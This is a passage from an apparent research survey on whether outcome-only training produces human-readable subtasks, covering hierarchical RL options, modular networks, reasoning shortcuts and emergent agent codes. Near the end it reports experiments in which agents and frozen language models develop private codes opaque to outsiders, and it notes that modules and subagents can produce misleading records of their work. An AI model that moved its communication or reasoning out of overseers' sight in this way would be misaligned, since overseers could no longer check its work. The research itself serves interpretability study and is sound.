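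In a grid of rooms, Solway and colleagues found that the best set of subtasks led to the doorways. When they simulated agents learning to reach a goal there, an agent with subtasks for reaching doorways learned much faster than one with no subtasks, while an agent with subtasks for walking into corners learned much more slowly. They also studied the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The best decomposition had three regions, one for each position of the largest disc, a division that people who know the puzzle would recognise.

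Some ties remain even under this objective. One layout used by Solway and colleagues has a single place linking two clusters, and that place can belong to either cluster, so two decompositions score exactly the same. The researchers also had to add small random differences to the penalties for moves so that the same route would always connect the same two points. The best decomposition of the rooms changed a little with these differences and sometimes singled out a cell near the middle of a room.

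### Aims that favour other places

An agent searching for a route can save effort by searching for one part at a time. Suppose that each of ten steps offers three choices and the agent tries every sequence. Without a subgoal, it has to check 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. With a subgoal at the doorway, at position 4, it has to check 3⁴ + 3⁶ = 810. With a subgoal in the middle, it has to check only 3⁵ + 3⁵ = 486, so the middle is a better subgoal than the doorway for reducing search.

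Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, built a general theory on this idea. The value of planning towards a subgoal is minus the sum of the number of steps in the plan and the time taken to find it. The best subgoals have the highest average value over all the journeys the agent might have to make. Because search time counts, they depend on how the agent searches. In a simple grid, a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the work for two systematic search methods but not for a random walk, which often reaches the goal by chance without passing through the subgoal.

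Another aim is faster exploration, since it helps an agent to get everywhere quickly when it does not know where the reward is. In *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) looked for options that shorten the time a random walk needs to visit every state. Their method places the states along a line so that neighbouring states tend to be close together, then adds options that join the two ends. In a four-room grid, eight such options reduced the expected time from 1,094.8 steps to 672.0. In the corridor, the method would join position 0 to position 10, so the doorway would not be a subgoal.

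All of these aims concern how fast an agent learns or plans. Klissarov and colleagues make a similar distinction among the benefits of hierarchy. They say that better exploration, credit assignment and transfer to new tasks lead to faster learning, but treat interpretability as a different kind of benefit, since it depends on whether people can understand the result. A tie-breaker can favour human subgoals only if the subgoals that save effort are also the ones people choose.

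### Which subgoals people choose

Solway and colleagues ran four experiments with students to find out. In the first, 40 people learned the layout of a town with ten locations by seeing only which locations were next to each other, never a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop, which they could ride to from anywhere while making deliveries. The town had two clusters joined by a single link, and people chose the two locations at the ends of the link 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance.

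The next two experiments left out the bus stop. In one, ten people named locations on the shortest route in any order, and they tended to start with the one that joined the two clusters. In the other, 21 people judged whether a location was on the route, and they were quicker when it lay on the border between clusters.

In the fourth experiment, 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi problems, some of which had two solutions with the same number of moves. These solutions would tie under a reward for using few moves, but one crossed between the three regions once and the other crossed twice. Seventeen people mostly took the solution with one crossing, and seven mostly took the other.

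These layouts all had obvious bottlenecks, so most theories predicted the same subgoals. Correa and colleagues compared theories on all 11,117 possible connected layouts of eight places and found that the theories often disagreed. They then tested 806 people on 30 of the layouts. The places appeared as icons in random positions around a circle, so distances on the screen did not reveal the layout. After 30 practice journeys, mixed with short filler trips, participants said which places they would use as subgoals.

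Correa and colleagues calculated how much better each theory predicted the answers than random guessing did. When the question asked directly for a subgoal, the search-cost theory scored 5,183 assuming a search that tries all short routes before longer ones, but only 687 assuming a random walk. The theory of Solway and colleagues scored 3,930. *Betweenness centrality*, a simple rule that picks places on many of the shortest routes between other places, scored highest, with 5,598. Its predictions were close to those of the best search-cost theory, so people may use something like it as a shortcut.

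People's routes were also somewhat related to the subgoals they later named. When several routes were equally short, 75.4% of the routes people took were consistent with those subgoals, compared with 70.5% for random choices among the shortest routes. The difference is small but statistically reliable. Because the instructions suggested that subgoals might help, the study is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of whether they would use any unprompted.

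Neural networks can pick up a similar preference. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained networks to predict shortest routes on the 30 layouts from the experiment above and 50 larger ones. When a journey had several shortest routes, they showed the network each one equally often, so the training data favoured none of them. The networks still favoured routes through places with high betweenness centrality, probably because the same weights handle many journeys and these places lie on many of the shortest routes. The preference was strongest early in training, then weakened but did not disappear. Networks that learned from random walks did not develop it.

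Although these networks learned from examples of good routes rather than from rewards, the result shows that training can favour human choices. But one type of network produced routes that looked human without building them in a human order. It could fill in the places on a route in any order, so Li and McClelland could treat the first place it filled in as its subgoal. These subgoals did not match the ones people choose. The network often began with a less central place and filled in the central ones midway through.

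People do not always choose the shortest description either. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) asked people to write small programs that made a robot switch on lights, and paid them more for shorter programs. They analysed the work of 171 people with little or no programming experience. One common solution cut 18 instructions to 13 by using the subroutine "walk, walk, walk, switch on the light" three times. People preferred it to a program that used another subroutine only twice, although neither program length nor the number of actions favoured it. The researchers explained such choices by assuming that a subroutine becomes more likely each time it is used. After n calls, n_k of them to subroutine k, the next call goes to k with probability n_k/(n + α), where α controls how readily people create new subroutines.

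### Staying close to a pretrained model

In the robot experiment, the model of people's choices gave every working program the same value of 1, so only the programs' prior probabilities distinguished them. Something similar happens when designers train a language model with a reward and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty is usually a weight β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. If the pretrained model gives decomposition d the probability p₀(d), and d earns reward R(d), the optimal trained model gives d a probability proportional to p₀(d) · exp(R(d)/β). Two decompositions with equal reward therefore keep their original odds. Suppose the pretrained model is a thousand times as likely to write "find a hotel near the river" as the code "7, blue". If both earn the same reward, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 after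 training. If the code earns 0.01 more and β is 0.01, the odds fall to about 368 to 1 in favour of plain English. With β at 0.001, they become about 22 to 1 in favour of the code. Of the possible tie-breakers, this one has the clearest link to human subgoals, because the pretrained model learned its habits from human text. But the penalty preserves those habits only when differences in reward are small relative to β, and it also preserves any bad habits the model learned from that text.

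### When readability costs nothing

An optimistic reply to this argument is that if several decompositions earn the same reward, a designer can choose the readable one without losing any task reward. The designer gives each decomposition d a readability score S(d) between 0 and 1, and trains the system to maximise R(d) + ε · S(d), where ε is tiny. Among decompositions with equal reward, the one with the highest readability score then wins. In the original corridor, with no limits or costs, a bonus of 0.001 for stopping at the doorway is enough to make that split score higher than every split that doesn't stop there.

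Even when the tie is not exact, the loss is limited. Let d be the decomposition that wins with the bonus and d* the one with the highest task reward. Since d wins,

R(d) + ε · S(d) ≥ R(d*) + ε · S(d*),

and therefore

R(d*) − R(d) ≤ ε · (S(d) − S(d*)) ≤ ε.

So the best system under the combined reward gives up at most ε of task reward. This is a strong argument that underdetermination doesn't make unreadable subtasks unavoidable, because a preference for readable subtasks can break an exact tie without reducing task reward.

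In practice, a tiny bonus can take a long time to have an effect. Suppose the manager whose choice between messages A and B wandered at random now gets a bonus of 0.01 for choosing A, the plainer message. At even odds, the bonus moves the log-odds towards A by an average of 0.00025 per attempt, while the random steps are about 0.05. Because the random steps partly cancel out, the bonus's total effect matches theirs after roughly 200² = 40,000 attempts. Subtracting the average return before each update would remove this noise, so every update would move the manager towards A.

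The reply also requires a readability scorer, and a scorer that judges only the wording may reward instructions that are readable but not faithful.

The bigger difficulty is that many ties are not exact. For the worker that can walk four steps, with a penalty of 0.01 per call and the doorway at position 5, the best split that stops at the doorway earns 0.96 and the best split overall earns 0.97. A bonus of 0.001 for stopping at the doorway does not change which split is best. The bonus has to be larger than 0.01, and the designer then gives up 0.01 of task reward for a subgoal people recognise, which may well be worthwhile.

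Language has a similar problem. In the corridor, swapping the names of two messages doesn't change the reward, so preferring the sensible names loses nothing. But "7, blue" is shorter than "find a hotel near the river", so a penalty on every word favours the code. Ought expects end-to-end training to find such advantages almost everywhere. If Ought is right, a designer would need to know roughly how much reward is lost by using clear instructions in each task, because a bonus for clarity large enough for one task may be too small for the next.

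## Experiments with hierarchical reinforcement learning agents

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning have often trained agents without adding a bonus for clear subtasks. The agents cross mazes, play video games or control simulated robots, and the researchers can record where one subtask ends and the next begins.

### Options trained on the task return alone

The option-critic, whose rule for ending options was discussed in the corridor example, is the most direct test of what the task reward produces alone. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, designed it to learn what each option does, when it stops and which option comes next, all at the same time and using only the return. The designer chooses the number of options but doesn't have to supply subgoals, example solutions or extra rewards.

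The option-critic agent was first tested in a grid of four rooms. The goal stayed in the east doorway for 1,000 attempts and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered from the move faster than two agents that had only single actions. Whether the agent had four or eight options, they were most likely to stop near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered.

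This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, because something in training favoured stopping places that people would also choose. This probably happened because the best direction often changes at a doorway. An option that works well for crossing one room can work poorly in the next, and training then makes it stop. But the first goal was also a doorway, which may have contributed, and a small grid of four rooms has few other natural places to stop.

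Bacon and colleagues also found options they could describe in words. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, an agent with two options used one for going up and the other for going down. In a game about rolling a ball through a maze, one option regularly took over near the goal. These descriptions are the researchers' own readings of example runs, and they didn't test whether other people would agree. The number of options may also matter, because an agent limited to two has little room for odd ones. None of these agents could learn how many kinds of subtask a task needs.

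### How options shrink or take over

In the Atari games, options tended to get shorter during training. Bacon and colleagues expected this because single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind. That explains why the agent loses nothing when its options shrink, but not why they shrink.

The training rule is part of the answer. It uses the quantity A from the corridor, which is the value of carrying on minus the value of choosing again. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that a positive A makes an option less likely to stop. But a real agent only has estimates of these values. Suppose two options are both worth 0.90 in some state, but the agent estimates them at 0.89 and 0.91. A manager that always picks the option with the higher estimate gives the state a value of 0.91. If the option estimated at 0.89 is running, A is −0.02 and training makes it more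 likely to stop. If the other one is running, A is 0 and nothing changes. With such a manager A is never positive, so errors in the estimates can only make options stop sooner. Managers that sometimes choose at random weaken this effect a little.

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding a margin of 0.01 to A. In the example, the two values become −0.01 and 0.01, so one option becomes more likely to stop and the other less likely. Too large a margin can cause the opposite collapse. With a margin of 0.05, the values are 0.03 and 0.05, so both options become less likely to stop, and whichever is running may continue to the end of the task.

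Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, produced both collapses by changing only the margin. They trained an option-critic agent with four options to steer a simulated robot through a maze of four rooms, and ran each setting five times. Some of their averages were:

| Margin | Steps per option | Shortest path | Training steps until learning levelled off |
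|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 31.4 | 91,826 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 112,610 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 239,665 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 500,579 |
| 0.10 | 33.4 | 41.8 | 500,336 |

With no margin, the options lasted about one step each, and the robot's path was as short as with five-step options. The reward was nearly the same for both decompositions, as the corridor argument predicts. With a margin of 0.08, a typical option lasted for most of the journey and the path was much longer. A single option can in principle also follow the best path, so the longer path was probably due to a failure of learning. The runs with this margin continued to the limit of about 500,000 training steps.

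In a separate comparison, Johnson and Weitzenfeld removed the stopping rule and made every option end after one step. The agent then needed 172,864 training steps instead of 118,490, but its path was about as long (31.8 steps instead of 31.5). The two experiments gave different results on whether one-step options speed up learning, but in both the final path was about the same length.

An option that stops at every step can also be hard to spot. Johnson and Weitzenfeld noticed that the manager often picked the same option several times in a row, so a map coloured by option still showed connected stretches. An observer could easily mistake these stretches for subtasks, although the agent was making a new decision at each step.

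### Charging for a switch

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified the margin in *When Waiting is not an Option* by arguing that choosing an option takes computation, while continuing with one takes hardly any. They therefore subtracted a penalty η from the reward whenever the agent switched options, which adds η to A in the training rule. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes η as how much better a new option should be than the current one to replace it.

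Longer options spread the charge over more steps. If an option carries on with probability κ at each step and the discount factor is γ, the average charge per step is

η(1 − γκ).

A one-step option has κ = 0 and incurs the full η at every step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the average falls to 0.109η.

Harb and colleagues studied the effect of a penalty for switching options in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without the penalty, the agent's options ended at every step, but with it, each option lasted for a long stretch and ended only at certain intersections, where the player must choose a direction. People would probably divide the route there too. The agent has little to gain by switching along a path between two intersections, so it has no reason to incur the penalty there, even though the penalty isn't defined in terms of intersections.

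The designer still chooses the charge, and the scores depended heavily on it. In the game Asterix, one version of the method scored 1,950 with no charge, 700 with a charge of 0.010 and 8,700 with 0.025. In Hero, it scored 2,625 with no charge, 0 with 0.005 and 13,835 with 0.010. Harb and colleagues picked the range of charges to suit the size of the rewards in these games, and they point out that the charge must be larger to have much effect in a game with many high rewards.

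It might seem better to let the agent learn the charge. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, showed why the return can't be used for this. With the agent's behaviour held fixed, the return after charges is

J_charged = J − (expected total of the charges),

so the charge that makes it highest is zero. The preference for longer subtasks has to come from outside the return.

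Ammoura and colleagues instead set a target for the charge in each state, equal to the running option's estimated lead over the best alternative, or zero if it has no lead. In a four-room maze, options under the ordinary option-critic lasted 1.46 steps on average, and the agent took 26.6 steps to reach the goal. With the new charge, options lasted 2.99 steps and the agent reached the goal in 19.1. Longer options are not always better, though. Another method, whose charge shrinks as an option gets longer, produced options of 27.3 steps, and the agent took 68.7 steps to reach the goal. Ammoura and colleagues also say their results are not evidence that the options had specialised meanings. If two options are worth exactly the same, their target charge is zero, so the method wouldn't help choose among the 512 splits of the corridor.

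### Rotating the goals

Options are identified only by number, but a manager can also give a worker goals defined by coordinates, such as a position for a robot's hand. The designer usually picks coordinates that people understand. In *Hierarchical Policy Learning Is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) changed the coordinates to test the effect on learning.

The agents controlled a simulated robot arm in two tasks, moving its gripper to a target, and picking up an object to place it elsewhere. In the two-level agent, a manager gave a worker goals as positions in three dimensions. The one-level agent, included for comparison, received the task's goal directly. Rotating two of the axes by 45 degrees did not slow learning for either agent.

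This is what the renaming argument would lead one to expect. The worker succeeds if it gets within a fixed distance of its goal, and a rotation R doesn't change distances:

|Rg − Rx| = |g − x|,

where g is the goal and x is the position the arm has reached. Take a goal 4 centimetres to the right of the gripper. In the original coordinates it is (4, 0), and after a 45-degree rotation it is (2.83, 2.83). A person who read the new numbers as distances right and forward would look in the wrong place, but a worker that has learned the rotated coordinates goes to the same spot. The reward is the same in both cases.

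Equal reward for two finished systems doesn't guarantee that training finds both equally easily, but in this experiment learning was about as fast with the rotation as without it. The symmetry wasn't perfect, because the manager could choose each coordinate only within a fixed range, and the rotation slightly changed which goals that range covered. Dwiel and colleagues imposed the rotation themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would drift away from readable coordinates on its own.

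Two other changes did more than rename the goals. A small amount of random noise slowed the one-level agent's learning but made almost no difference to the two-level agent. With an extra coordinate that was always zero, the one-level agent learned as before, but the two-level agent had not learned the task after 100 rounds of training. It had needed about 10 rounds without the extra coordinate.

Dwiel and colleagues suspected that the manager was setting impossible goals. The arm can't move along the extra coordinate, so it can't reach a goal far from zero in that direction, and the manager has to learn this by trial and error. They penalised unreachable goals and let the manager learn from the positions the worker reached, but neither measure solved the problem. So rotating the axes didn't affect training, but the goals had to be ones the worker could carry out. In this case, that requirement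 favoured the coordinates a person would choose over ones with useless additions, though a rotated version of the person's coordinates would have been just as good.

### Whether the gains depend on meaningful subgoals

If hierarchical agents learned faster because their subgoals were meaningful, training might favour such subgoals after all. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, push a small block to a target in the open, or do the same in a maze. Hierarchical agents did well, while ordinary flat agents made hardly any progress.

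The goals in the manager-worker agents were changes in the robot's position on the floor. These goals are easy to interpret, but the researchers chose them. The question was which part of the system produced the advantage.

Nachum and colleagues first trained a flat agent on data drawn 70% from its own attempts and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. Provided it learned from the summed rewards of several steps, the flat agent matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks and did slightly worse on the corridor. This suggests that learning in terms of meaningful goals is not the main advantage of hierarchy, because the flat agent still worked with single joint movements.

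This suggested that the hierarchical agents' advantage was mostly better exploration. To check, Nachum and colleagues built two simpler systems that explored in a similar way. One switched every few steps between an agent that pursued the task reward and an agent that walked towards random positions. The other had no manager or subgoals. It had five agents that all pursued the task reward, and it picked one at random to act for a few steps at a time. Each system matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks, but the two fell short on different tasks.

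On most of these tasks, the gains didn't depend on a manager choosing subgoals, let alone subgoals that made sense to people. Meaningful goals may still have helped with exploration, since heading for random positions on the floor works better than moving the joints at random. But these goals were meaningful only in that they were positions rather than joint forces, and judging by the robot arm, rotated positions would probably have worked as well. Nachum and colleagues studied only subtasks of fixed length and didn't test whether the learned skills carried over to new tasks, where a shared subgoal such as a doorway would help.

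Johnson and Weitzenfeld also considered exploration more important than the quality of subgoals. They compared the options their agent learned with a version in which options could end only at the doorways and the goal. The doorway version took 350,398 training steps, compared with 163,815 for the learned options, and its path was 43.4 steps long, compared with 32.4. They thought the doorway version explored less because it had fewer chances to try another option. They had no measure of how good a subgoal was, so the result doesn't show that doorways are bad places to divide the journey. Their agent also had to learn the routes to the doorways, whereas Sutton and colleagues had given theirs ready-made routes to the hallways.

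People might also choose a sensible set of subtasks that suits one job but not the next. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) provides an example with simulated two-legged robots. Each skill controls one or more of five features: how far forward the robot is, its height, the tilt of its torso and the position of each foot. This gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 skills. The robots first practised these skills without any task reward, then used them to jump hurdles, duck under bars, climb stairs, kick a ball or balance a pole.

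A different set of skills was best for exploring each task, and no single skill was best overall. Earlier work often assumed that the basic skill should be moving the body from place to place, which suits a maze but is less useful for balancing a pole. On every task, a system that chose which features to control as it went along did at least as well as one with a general-purpose skill. All 31 skills are fairly easy to describe because the researchers picked the five features. The task reward affected which skills the robot used, but not how they were defined.

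### Giving each option its own reward

A designer can go further and use a separate reward to define each option's purpose. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* presents a method, SOL, that does this for up to five options. The manager learns from the task reward and chooses both an option and how long to run it, from 1 to 128 steps.

One test of SOL puts the agent in a room with too many zombies to fight at once. The agent gets points for killing zombies and can recover in a temple the zombies can't enter. SOL has one option rewarded for the change in score and another for the change in health. Recovery takes dozens of steps and earns no points, so agents trained only on the score tended to stop doing it. They levelled off at about five kills, while SOL kept improving. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from the goal, SOL had options with rewards for moving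 in each of four directions and for the task itself. It succeeded about 70% of the time, and the other agents never did.

The extra rewards weren't enough without the hierarchy. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, a flat agent trained for 30 billion steps on a weighted sum of the score and health rewards did no better than a flat agent with the score alone, probably because a reward for staying healthy discourages fighting. SOL scored higher than both flat agents and a hierarchical agent without the option rewards, which suggests that keeping the two aims in separate options and letting the manager choose when to pursue each one helped.

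Giving each option its own reward also determines which name fits which option. In the corridor, the manager and the worker could swap "middle" and "end" and earn the same return, but if the health option and the score option swapped behaviour, each would earn less of its own reward. A person can therefore read the manager's choice as "now recover" or "now fight" with some confidence. The name describes what the reward measures, not everything the option does, since running away and resting may both protect the agent's health. The SOL researchers found in recorded runs that the options raised their own rewards and that the manager chose between them according to the situation.

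Someone still has to write the rewards, which took a couple of lines of code in these environments because the game already provides health and score. The researchers leave open how to get such rewards in other settings, but suggest having a language model write them or rewarding options for being different from each other. Rewarding difference would leave the options' names arbitrary again, for the reason given in the renaming argument.

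A language model could also bring in habits learned from human text, which these agents lack. An agent that starts with random weights has never seen anyone describe a task, so any human idea of a subtask has to come from the environment or the designer's choices. In MaestroMotif, a related method discussed in the SOL paper, a language model with fixed weights is the manager that chooses among the learned skills.

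## Experiments with modules and messages trained through a joint result

The maze and video game experiments had no agreed list of correct subtasks to compare the agents with. Researchers who build networks from parts, or *modules*, can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves, because they then know how the work should be divided. Most of these networks learn from correct answers instead of rewards. Training lowers a *loss*, which measures the error in the final output. Like an outcome reward, this loss doesn't depend on which module did what.

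### A better division that training misses

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from known rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. The correct output is

y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂,

where each rule has its own α and β. The researchers gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules, hoping that each module would learn one rule. They compared four kinds of network, all of which received the rule label:

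- The *monolithic* network has no separate modules.
- In the *modular* network, each module produces an answer and a confidence score from the numbers and the label. The output is the sum of the answers, weighted by confidence.
- The third network is also modular, but the weights depend only on the rule label.
- The fourth has the correct assignment of rules to modules built in.

*Collapse* occurs when a network underuses some of its modules. One measure is 1 − R × (the share of work done by the least-used module). *Specialisation* means that different modules handle different rules. One measure is how little the choice of module indicates about the rule, scored from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no connection. Suppose four modules share four equally common rules. If one module is idle and another handles two rules, the collapse score is 1 and the specialisation score is 0.25. If every module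 contributes equally to every rule, the collapse score is 0 but the specialisation score is 1, so a network can use all its modules without dividing the rules among them.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The network with the correct assignment usually performed best, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. The ordinary modular network generally beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly. Its collapse and specialisation scores got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules by the rule label alone helped a little but left the network far from the correct division.

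With many rules, the intended division had a lower loss than the others, and the modular network could have represented it. Each training step used new data, so the training objective was the same as the loss on ordinary test data. Training therefore missed a better solution that was available, which is a failure of optimisation. A better search method can fix that, but it can't fix underdetermination, where there is no better solution to find. The researchers didn't tune the training settings for each network, and careful tuning might have closed part of the gap.

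Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, found a better search method for a similar problem. They point out that a collapsed network fits the data worse than one that uses all its modules. Collapse happens because a module that is slightly ahead early on gets more examples, learns faster and then gets more examples still. Their method starts by assigning modules to examples at random. It then repeatedly tries a few other assignments for some of the examples, keeps the best, and trains the modules for many steps on the assignments it has kept. In a test where some inputs had to be rotated and others rescaled, each of two modules learned one of the operations perfectly. This test is easier than the one with 32 rules, but it shows that training on the final result can find a known division when the search is good enough.

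Designers can also add a term to the loss. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained image classifiers in which only one module in a layer was active for each image. Their added term, which doesn't use the image labels, rewards a confident choice of module for each image and balanced use of the modules across images. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and the network sent images from related classes to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. For example, some modules responded mostly to dogs and others to vehicles.

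A random but balanced division would satisfy the extra term just as well, so the recognisable groups probably come from the images and the classification task. This is further evidence against the strong form of the claim. But nothing determines which module processes the dogs. Mittal and colleagues allowed for this kind of tie by comparing each network with the nearest one-to-one assignment of rules to modules. With four rules, all 4! = 24 such assignments count as perfect.

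Even when a network finds the right division, the exact output of each module may remain undetermined. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, a 2025 paper, reports a network whose modules learned the known component functions, but only up to scaling and an added constant. If the final output depends on the sum of two modules' outputs, one module can add 3 and the other subtract 3 without changing the final output.

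### Modules that do not do their named jobs

A *neural module network* answers a question by running a small program. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, counts them, keeps the black ones, counts those and checks that the two numbers match. Each step has its own module, and the program looks like an explanation of the answer.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether the modules did what their names suggested. In one set of experiments, the network had to judge whether a sentence about two images was true. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so any errors came from the modules. For 536 examples, they marked the objects that each module should have picked out, and scored the modules from 0 to 1 on how well their choices matched. The highest possible score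 was 0.89 because of the software that proposed the candidate objects.

| Counting module and training | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible network that sees image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simple sum of the probabilities it receives | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, with "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
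| As above, with each word also encoded separately | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate of these networks was also the least faithful. Its counting module received the image as input and could locate the dogs itself, so training put little pressure on the "find" module to do so. In one case "find" produced meaningless probabilities for most of the candidate objects, yet the network gave the correct count of three. The third and fourth rows are nearly tied. Pretraining "find" and "filter" on another dataset that supplied the correct objects improved faithfulness without changing accuracy. From the first row to the last, faithfulness rose and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Limiting a module's abilities can therefore reduce accuracy, and a reward for accuracy alone would then favour the unfaithful network.

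The results were similar for questions about written passages. Showing some modules which numbers and dates to pick out cut their deviation from the correct outputs from 11.2 to 6.5, but the score for answers barely changed, from 65.3 to 65.7. In another experiment, adding a module that could answer directly from the passage raised the score from 60.8 to 63.5 but also raised the deviation of the other modules from 6.9 to 9.5.

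Faithful modules sometimes helped with new kinds of questions. When the researchers trained the passage network on questions about maximums and "greater than", and tested it on minimums and "less than", supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. On images, however, faithful networks did not handle new programs better, and the least faithful network tended to do best.

Berlot-Attwell's review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) describes how information leaks between modules. If the module for "left of" can also see the rest of the question, it may learn to find objects that are both red and to the left, making the separate "red" filter unnecessary. In a network that Liu and colleagues trained to mark objects in images, however, most modules did their named jobs, although one only prepared the input for others. Berlot-Attwell notes that supervising the modules requires extra labelled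 data, while restricting them limits what they can learn later.

A named module resembles a subagent with a one-word subtask instruction. But a language model has already learned what "find the dogs" means, whereas these modules had to learn their jobs largely from whether the final answer was right. The leak is probably more relevant to language models. A subagent that receives the user's whole request along with its instruction could also do another subagent's subtask, and the record of subtasks would then be misleading.

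### Right answers from wrong concepts

In some systems, a network recognises concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into an answer. When such a system gets the right answers despite misidentifying the concepts, researchers call it a *reasoning shortcut*. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a driving system with a rule to stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If the network always confuses the two, the car still stops. The correct and the confused network have the same accuracy, so training does not favour either.

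*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses sums of handwritten digits. If the network learns only that two digits add up to 10, they could be any of nine ordered pairs, such as 1 and 9 or 2 and 8. One labelled image of each digit is enough to resolve the ambiguity.

More varied tasks can also help. Suppose every training pair adds up to 10, and the network reads each digit d as 10 − d, so that a 3 becomes a 7. The two readings add up to 20 − 10 = 10, so its answer is always right. But if the training data also include two 1s with the answer 2, the network reads them as 9 + 9 = 18 and gets it wrong. Adding this one kind of sum removes this shortcut without any digit labels.

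It is hard to be sure that no shortcuts remain. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a method that checks whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings, and adds rules until it does. They also prove that this check is coNP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. An orchestrator's instructions are written in ordinary language rather than as a short list of fixed rules, so ruling out every unintended reading would be even harder.

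Ties like these can also make tests misleading. Adding 2 and then 3 gives the same result as adding 3 and then 2, so a model that has seen only the first sequence can pass a test on the second without having learned to combine the steps in a new way. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many positive results for models that answer directly may be artefacts of this kind of benchmark design.

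### Codes that two agents invent

In a signalling game, one agent knows something that another needs, and both earn a reward if the second agent acts correctly. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a version with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner had to find out two attributes of an object that only an answerer could see. Each agent spoke twice, using symbols that initially had no meaning, and both received a reward of 1 for a correct final guess and −10 for a wrong one.

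When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a red, filled triangle. The agents got every training object right but only 25.6% of new ones, because they had no code for an unfamiliar combination of attributes.

The researchers then cut the vocabularies to three question symbols, one for each attribute, and twelve answer symbols, one for each value. The questioner used its first symbol to name a pair of attributes, and the answerer's two symbols had a meaning only in combination. A person would probably use a separate symbol for each idea, such as "colour" or "blue". The agents again got all the training objects right, and 38.5% of new ones.

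Each symbol acquired a consistent meaning only when the answerer had just four symbols and no memory of the previous round. The questioner used Y for shape, X for colour and Z for style. When asked about colour, the answerer always used 1 for blue. The score on new objects rose to 74.4%.

All three codes earned the full reward in training, so the differences between them reflect underdetermination rather than a failure to find the best solution. Kottur and colleagues say that the code with consistent meanings was one of the optimal policies, but that agents tended to find other equally useful ones. Among these equally rewarded codes, the limits on vocabulary and memory favoured one that people could learn from a short dictionary, though the meanings of its symbols were still arbitrary, and 1 could just as well have meant red.

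These agents started with no language, unlike an orchestrator. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) had two language models from different providers play a similar game. The models' weights stayed fixed, and a separate program for each model rewrote its prompt based on its scores. One model saw an object of four letters, each with eight possible values, and sent a message of twelve symbols from an alphabet of two. The other had to pick the object from eight candidates, and both received a single bit indicating whether the choice was right.

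The pair developed a code with three symbols for each letter, which also worked for objects they hadn't seen. A harder version, in which the message was too short for separate blocks, worked only in some runs, and only after the researchers changed the training procedure. A message such as "ggmmgmgmmmmm" means nothing to an outsider, but the models could learn only through their prompts, so in successful runs the prompts contained the code in plain text. The experiment shows that a pair can develop a private code even when the receiver's weights are fixed, if its prompt can change. It doesn't show that language models would abandon English if they were free to use it, because the researchers chose the unfamiliar alphabet.

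### Agents that start with English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied agents that already knew some English. One agent translated French image captions into English, and another translated that English into German. The researchers had trained each on human translations first. They then trained them together, rewarding the first agent according to how probable the second found the correct German sentence. No part of this reward depended on the English. They measured both translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation:

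| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent continues to learn | 27.18 | 22.37 |
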